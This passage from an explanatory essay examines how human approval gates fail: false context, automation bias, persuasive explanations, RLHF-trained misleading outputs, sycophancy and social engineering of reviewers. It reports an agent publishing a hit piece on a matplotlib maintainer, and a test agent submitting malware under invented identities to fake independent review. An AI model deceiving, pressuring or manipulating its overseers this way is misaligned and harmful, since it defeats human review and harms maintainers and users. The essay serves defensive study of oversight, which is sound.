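With m at 10%, this gives the following.

| Reviewers | Display always accurate | Display false for 1% of harmful requests | Display false for all harmful requests |
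|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 100% |

A display that is false just 1% of the time makes three reviewers eleven times as likely to approve a harmful request, and doubling the number of reviewers barely helps. An attacker who controls the display can falsify it every time. Real reviewers might occasionally notice something odd, so the chance that they all miss a harmful request may stay a little below 100%, but adding more reviewers who see the same display barely lowers it.

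Bybit's three-signature rule did protect it against a thief who stole one signer's key or a single dishonest executive, since neither could have moved the money alone. But the rule only set how many people had to sign, and all of them used the same source of information, so the attackers needed to falsify only that source.

The hardware wallets could have supplied separate information. If each signer had a 20% chance of noticing the problem on their own device, all three would have missed it 51% of the time (0.8³). With a 50% chance each, all three would have missed it 12.5% of the time. Both figures again assume independent errors, which is doubtful here because the signers all expected the same transfer, and any of them may have assumed that the others had checked.

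Information is independent only if it reaches the reviewer by a route that the same attacker or mistake wouldn't also affect. A reviewer who opened Safe's page on a second computer would have seen the same forgery, but other software that decoded the raw instruction could have exposed it. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing each transaction with preset rules might also have stopped the theft.

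The same test applies to an agent's reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. Such a claim still has only one source, even though two agents have reported it. Likewise, if three managers approve a software release because each has read the agent's statement that the tests passed, all three approvals depend on that one statement. Having one manager read the test program's own log would add more protection than a fourth approval.

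## Why reviewers defer to a machine's recommendation and explanation

A manager who could open the test program's log may still approve a release without looking at it, because the agent has already reported that the tests passed. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Unlike a reviewer given false context, who lacks the information they need, a reviewer with automation bias has it or could easily get it. This can happen even when nobody is attacking the reviewer and the machine has no intention to mislead.

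Approval gates are especially prone to this because a request to run a command is already a recommendation to run it.

### Two kinds of error

A person makes an error of commission when they do something wrong because a machine recommended it. For example, a programmer might approve a coding agent's proposal to delete a folder it describes as unused, even though the file dates on the screen show that a colleague worked there yesterday. A person makes an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If an automated guard marks risky requests in red, a programmer who reads only the red ones may approve a harmful request that the guard failed to mark. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people made both errors with automated systems that didn't use AI.

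Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a system less carefully because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention. A busy person attends less to whatever seems reliable and more to everything else.

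Deferring to a machine can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a machine answers them correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of questions, and the machine will be right in 69% of those disagreements (18 of the 26 points). A reviewer who always defers will be right more often than one who never does. But they will never stop one of the machine's errors, so their approval is worthless as a safeguard. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so the useful experiments report separately what people did when the machine was wrong.

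### When the machine is right and when it is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

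| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were nearly indistinguishable when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would catch an error.

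These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap includes any help from the right suggestions. The simulated product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, probably more often than a hospital would accept. Readers might trust a more accurate product more, which could make its rare errors harder to catch.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a system in which a language model looks up medical texts and cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

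The published counts make it possible to work out how this improvement divides between the questions CORA got right and those it got wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The advice made the physicians better at answering questions but worse at catching CORA's mistakes. If their job had been to review CORA, they would have failed to correct about a third of the mistakes they could otherwise have corrected, and the rise in average accuracy would have hidden this.

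Automation bias can look much smaller depending on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts' estimates crossed a 25% threshold 67 times after they saw the advice, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a correct answer. The same method gives a rate of 2% for CORA (17 of 736 decisions), but the rate was 35% among the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

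Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

### How far expertise protects

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists were roughly twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still rated fewer than half of the images correctly. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a larger benefit from experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries, on brain scans. When AI software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With so few readers, though, one or two unusually sceptical people could account for much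 of the difference.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, on skin diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Comparing clinicians with lay people doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the groups had different tasks. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of working out which diseases an image might show, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

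The physicians' resistance also weakened when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This matters at approval gates, where reviewers nearly always see the proposed action first unless the design makes them decide beforehand. But deciding first doesn't fully protect reviewers. Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

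Knowing about AI seems to protect reviewers less than knowing the subject does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, and physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't rule out that it helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores.

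A later trial suggests that specific warnings help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating by three other language models of how accurate its advice was likely to be. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). People may defer partly because nothing on the screen shows them which recommendations to doubt.

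Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced people over-rely on AI especially when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. People also have the most reason to use an agent for such tasks.

### How an explanation persuades without informing

An explanation should help a reviewer tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it can do so only if explanations of bad recommendations are noticeably worse. If they sound just as good, the reviewer will accept more recommendations of both kinds. In signal detection terms, a useful explanation raises the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, while a merely persuasive one raises only their criterion for rejecting, c.

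Chanda and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether the texts CORA cited supported CORA's answer. The table covers the decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician at first wrong: physician changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
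| CORA wrong, physician at first right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, the physicians' hit rate without apparent support was 92% and their false-alarm rate 66% (d′ about 1.0, c about −0.9). With apparent support, the rates fell to 35% and 23% (d′ about 0.3, c about 0.6). The physicians became far more willing to accept advice, as the higher c shows, and, if anything, worse at telling whether it was right, as the lower d′ suggests.

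These estimates are based on small numbers, and the hits and false alarms come from different situations: the physicians had started out right in one and wrong in the other. The researchers also didn't assign the citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Still, no text could really have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians who saw support for one were mistaken about the evidence as well.

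The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations, because CORA was right 93% of the time on questions where most of them saw support, compared with 66% otherwise. But a text can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when this was the case. The researchers also cite work in which people trusted answers with citations more even when the citations had been chosen at random, and a study in which heat maps on medical images made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

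In Xu's experiment, explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations help on average when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would raise accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, and a company testing the feature would probably keep it, even though users would be much worse at catching the remaining errors. Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, whereas clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

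Other medical studies found similar effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), a study with only three doctors, found that explanations from a language model made them significantly more likely to agree with a given diagnosis, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

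But explanations can also improve judgement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier study of this approach, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The explanations in that study marked the relevant region of the image and described it in terms that closely matched the clinicians' own.

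Explanations of that kind may work better because a dermatologist can compare them with the image. Similarly, a programmer can check the dates if a coding agent says that nobody has changed a folder since March, but has nothing to check if the agent only says "This is a routine clean-up step."

### Training that rewards looking right

The way developers train language models could produce persuasive but wrong explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so if they miss certain errors, training will not discourage those errors and may encourage them.

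A little algebra shows how. Let q be the share of outputs that are right, r the share of right outputs that raters approve, and w the share of wrong outputs they approve. The overall approval rate is

A = q × r + (1 − q) × w

Suppose half of the outputs are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 65%. Increasing the share of right outputs to 60% raises approval to 70%. If wrong outputs instead become more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75% even though no more outputs are right. Training favours whichever change is easier to achieve. The gain from extra accuracy is proportional to the gap between the two approval rates, so it shrinks as wrong outputs become more convincing.

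Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two rewards, one based on judgements of similar answers and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

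Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. They also approved a much larger share of the wrong outputs.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
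| Reading, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, but wrong programs often passed every test. In the reading task, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (roughly 3,700 words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

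*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) argues that faults in the training set-up produced much of this effect. It reports that the software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable during training, and that the model assigning the rewards was never given the passages. Training could therefore reward a convincing argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer, so in the algebra above q could hardly rise, leaving only w to change.

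When they reran the version based on general preferences with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared, so the choice of model may explain part of the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human judges. Wen, the original study's first author, told them that the text was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passages either. They reply that those judges had other help.

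This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that people approved many more wrong answers once the model had become better at arguing for them. It also leaves open what happens when a task is too hard for the model, or for the people rating its answers, to get right reliably. In that case, much as with the shortened passages, training can raise approval more easily than accuracy.

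Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general incentive, and they say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known failure of training for approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of the truth. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o over this in April 2025, a date that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes from the company's own account. *Position* (2026) explains that when raters prefer affirmation, training teaches a model to endorse what users already believe. Users may not notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that people in one study trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased.

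Research on invented citations offers more direct evidence, but it doesn't settle the cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training. Later-stage models invented more citations, and asking for sources increased invented citations far more in them than in models with only the initial training. This is consistent with training that rewards answers for looking well supported. But training also makes models follow instructions more readily, and a model asked for sources it can't look up may invent some for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward.

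Approval gates could make the problem worse if developers used reviewers' decisions as training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe, but don't measure, a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent rationales without much thought, developers treat those approvals as successes, and the next version of the agent writes smoother summaries that are even easier to approve. An agent trained on approvals from Claude Code, where the approval rate is 97%, would learn very little about which commands were safe.

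### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice that is correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It can do as much harm. Chanda's physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA could have corrected them, while CORA led them to abandon a right answer in only 17 decisions.

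CORA itself was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who saw its answers and used their own judgement averaged 82.6%, so a physician who simply copied CORA would have done better. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar problem in a randomised trial. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although *AI Consilium* notes that GPT-4 did well on its own.

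Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would lead them to follow less wrong advice but also to ignore more right advice. If Chanda's physicians had treated all of CORA's advice as they treated advice without apparent support, they would have kept about 13 more of their 48 right answers (44 instead of 31). But they would have accepted about 52 fewer of the 171 useful corrections (58 instead of 110). The extra suspicion would have done more good than harm only if following wrong advice were more than four times as harmful as ignoring right advice.

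It could easily be that harmful at an approval gate. With Turan's 50 to 1 ratio, the suspicious reviewers do much better. But they also reject about two thirds of the good advice, and a team whose reviewer rejected sound requests at that rate would probably soon look for a way to bypass the gate.

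## Social engineering aimed at people who approve

A reviewer who often says no will hear complaints, even from people whose requests were honest. Social engineers exploit the discomfort of refusing, which can seem insubordinate, slow or unkind.

### How pressure changes the answer

The accounts clerk who released an odd transfer for the finance director was under pressure from both authority and urgency. Directors are usually entitled to order payments and can make life difficult for people who delay them, so a clerk has good reason to defer. And when a deal is about to close, spending ten minutes on a phone call to the supplier can seem like a mistake.

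Familiarity works more slowly. If a colleague's last fifty requests were fine, the clerk looks less closely at the fifty-first. If the colleague has also covered for the clerk during an illness, reciprocity makes refusing feel ungrateful. Small prior commitments also make refusal harder, because a clerk who has approved a deposit and a first instalment can hardly question the second without admitting that the earlier approvals may have been wrong.

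Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much damage this could do. In the formula for the best criterion, authority and urgency make a wrong refusal seem worse, and reciprocity probably does too. Familiarity makes the request seem less likely to be harmful. For example, a reviewer might have a d′ of 3, know that 1% of requests are harmful, and treat a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

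| What the reviewer comes to believe | Criterion c | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.2 | 10% |
| Wrongly refusing is ten times as costly as before | 1.0 | 31% |
| This requester is ten times less likely to send something harmful | 1.0 | 31% |
| Both | 1.8 | 60% |

The factor of ten is only an illustration. The reviewer in the last row can tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but still approves most of the harmful ones. Trusting a familiar requester is sensible on average, but it fails when someone has become familiar in order to be trusted.

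### Why a reviewer is not an ordinary phishing target

In ordinary phishing, an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. Security software may notice the unauthorized login if it comes from an unusual place, and the company can cancel the password. An attacker who tricks a reviewer gets a real approval. The system records that the right person agreed through the proper channel, so an auditor who later reads the log finds nothing out of order. By then the money may have left the bank, or thousands of computers may have installed the new software.

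Standard advice also suits reviewers poorly. Anti-phishing training teaches people to distrust unexpected requests from strangers, but handling such requests is a large part of an open-source maintainer's job, because anyone may propose changes to the program and the maintainer decides which to accept.

Reviewers also have some advantages. They expect to refuse some requests, they can ask for evidence, and in open-source projects anyone can read a request and object.

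### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan won enough of his trust to publish official versions, then hid a backdoor in two of them. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in on computers running several popular kinds of Linux. Cox (2024) reconstructs these events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, largely from public emails and code records.

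Tan sent a first small change in October 2021. That change and the ones that followed were harmless, even in retrospect. Collin began accepting Tan's changes in February 2022.

On 22 April an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's changes was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. On 19 May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that "my resources are too limited". He added that Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future.

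The complaints then became personal. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest or no longer cared, and that there would be no progress until someone new took over. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Six days later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's health but that the community wanted more, and asked why Collin didn't hand XZ over. On 29 June, 68 days after the first complaint, Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

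Tan's formal role then grew in small steps. Tan joined the project's GitHub group in October, began receiving bug reports alongside Collin in November, and was adding code directly by the end of December. Tan first published an official release in March 2023, eleven months before the backdoor.

This case shows most of the influences described above. Tan's private help gave Collin a reason to be grateful, and months of sound work made Tan familiar. The complaints created urgency, and because they came from two accounts, they looked like the view of users in general. By the time Collin gave Tan direct access, he had praised Tan in public and had more or less promised the promotion.

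The two accounts were probably fakes. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that this is a widespread belief, and Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, treats Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities that pressed Collin towards a handover.

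It is less clear how much the pressure achieved. Cox thinks it worked, but Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages. Collin was overworked and had one reliable volunteer, so he might have promoted Tan anyway. The complaints may only have hastened the decision, or discouraged him from looking for somebody else. Neither Collin nor Tan replied to questions from The Intercept (2024).

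Collin never approved the backdoor. Tan was a co-maintainer by then and, as The Intercept notes, could add code without anybody's approval. A programmer who tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command gives up later checks in much the same way, although Collin's standing approval covered a person rather than a command. Closer reading of Tan's changes in 2022 would not have helped, since there was nothing wrong with them. A security expert quoted by Duo similarly said that detection was hard because the attacker was "legitimately authorized" to publish the software.

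Tan's position then influenced the next reviewers, the people who choose which program versions go into each kind of Linux. When some of them began seeing errors in early March 2024, Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. On 25 March someone using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian, a widely used kind of Linux, to adopt the newest version, and messages from other unknown addresses supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

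None of these reviewers found the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by accident while investigating a delay of about half a second, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He warned the Linux distributions privately on 28 March and the public the next day, almost five weeks after the first harmful release.

The operation took more than two years of competent work, which must deter many attackers. AI agents could greatly reduce that effort. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun that sent technically correct fixes to popular projects and quickly built a reputation that would take a human developer months to build. If that becomes common, maintainers will be able to infer less about a contributor from a record of good contributions.

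### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". According to Willison (2026), the code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the pull request. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. In the post, it complained that he had rejected the code only because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media.

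Shambaugh gives his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*: Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to limit the burden on its volunteers, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The attack didn't change Shambaugh's decision, but it had some effect on onlookers. By his own informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. A maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal has a reason to refuse less often, so the post could still affect later decisions, including those of maintainers who only read about it. Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an AI agent,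 understood how such agents worked, and had time to publish a reply that day.

It remains uncertain whether a person directed the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. It was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared 8 hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point.

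The operator later came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment, denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it was published. They usually replied to the agent in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also shared a file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions not to "stand down" or let humans intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

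Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are the estimates of one person, the target of the attack, and nobody can verify the operator's statement or the file. Another reason for caution is 404 Media's observation that a huge amount of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people.

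### Fake identities in a British safety test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had much fuller records of its own case. In July 2026 it ran two simulated hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

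In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken a public open-source project for part of its exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and tried to get the maintainers to accept it. Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and spoke to Sinan Can Demir, who had posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware. Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had been looking for projects to help with.

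The agent denied it. A second account, which the agent had created in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, then said the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning, in extracts from AISI's technical report in Willison (2026), shows that the agent wanted the second account's comment to pass for independent feedback.

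This imitated a safeguard that maintainers rely on. Someone unsure about a stranger's code would want a second opinion, and the thread now seemed to contain one. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

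AISI correctly credits the refusal to a human maintainer, but Reuters' account suggests that the maintainer had help from Demir, an outsider with no role in the approval decision. The agent had also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented identities. If the whole exchange had taken place by email, Demir could not have seen it. Reuters could not reach the maintainer who refused, so nobody knows how persuasive that maintainer found the messages.

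AISI says it never told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, this was the first deception "of this severity" that AISI had seen aimed at a real person without prompting. But AISI did create the conditions for it by setting the agents a hacking task, giving them open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not telling them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, although agents exceeded those limits in correctly configured runs too. AISI is uncertain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

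So there is good evidence that no human chose this deception, although it comes from the organisation whose test went wrong. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the matplotlib case, the evidence on the same question is mostly an anonymous statement.

Both attempts failed, but that is weak evidence of how often such pressure works. An approval obtained by pressure looks like any other in the log, and even a very serious one can be discovered by luck, as XZ was.

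### How persuasive AI systems are

Researchers have measured AI persuasion mainly by its effect on opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough comparison with skilled humans, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

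| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | How much more AI shifted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

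The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been chance. (The last figure in the table comes from the coaching experiment alone, the others from all three experiments combined.)

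The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

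Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, which may not be how they persuade best.

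When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Whether this would work on a trained reviewer

Some of these results are worrying for approval gates. The effect fades within months, but a reviewer only has to be convinced until they press "approve". Many reviewers also decide based on text, often in less time than it would take to check even one of 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they didn't test any.

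There are also good reasons to doubt that these results apply to reviewers. The participants had no duty to resist, whereas a clerk who releases money to a thief may lose their job. A view about government policy isn't right or wrong in the way that a payment is fraudulent or genuine, and giving up to £1 to a children's charity isn't really a mistake. The participants had also volunteered to talk, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, but a reviewer can decline to discuss a request.

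Subject knowledge helped only a little in these experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures don't measure how far each group moved in total, and knowing about a policy is different from being trained to review requests.

A checklist might protect reviewers better because it can replace a question of judgement with a question of fact. If the clerk must phone the supplier on a number already on file before paying into a new account, whether the call took place doesn't depend on how persuasive the request is. The persuader would have to argue for an exception or make it look as if someone had already done the check. The Lena Brandt account did the second, and a maintainer's checklist might well include "someone else has reviewed the code".

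No published experiment seems to have tested AI persuasion on trained reviewers who have a checklist, real responsibility and a mix of harmful and harmless requests to decide on. Hackenburg's persuaders and participants were strangers, so it is also unknown how reviewers would respond to an agent that had been useful to them for months, as Tan was to Collin. An experiment could give reviewers the same requests with no message, a message from a skilled human, or a message from an AI. It would need to count approvals of both kinds of request to show whether the messages make reviewers worse at telling harmful from harmless (lower d′) or only more willing to approve (raise c). A checklist that helped with one of these problems might not help with the other.

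## What protects a reviewer, and how well it works

A rule that a clerk must phone the supplier before paying into a new account protects against forged invoices and pressure from a director in a hurry. It doesn't help if the clerk has stopped reading requests, and it adds to the clerk's work. Other protections are just as narrow, and researchers have tested few of them on people who approve real requests.

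| Problem | Protection | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Fewer escalations | Helps in simulation, no clear benefit in one small experiment | More actions run unreviewed |
| Approval fatigue | Breaks and rotation | Breaks restored detection on long watches | More staff |
| Rarity of harmful requests | Planted test requests | Frequent targets with feedback raised detection in visual search | Extra decisions, false alarms, surveillance |
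| False context | Preview of effects | Large benefit for AI approvers | Computing time, fewer tasks finished |
| False context | Separate source of information | Good reasons, little measurement | Minutes per request |
| Automation bias | Judgement before advice | Partial protection in medical experiments | Slower, and users may dislike it |
| Social engineering | Call-backs, delays, separation of duties | Good reasons, little measurement | Honest requests wait |

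### Fewer requests, rested reviewers and planted tests

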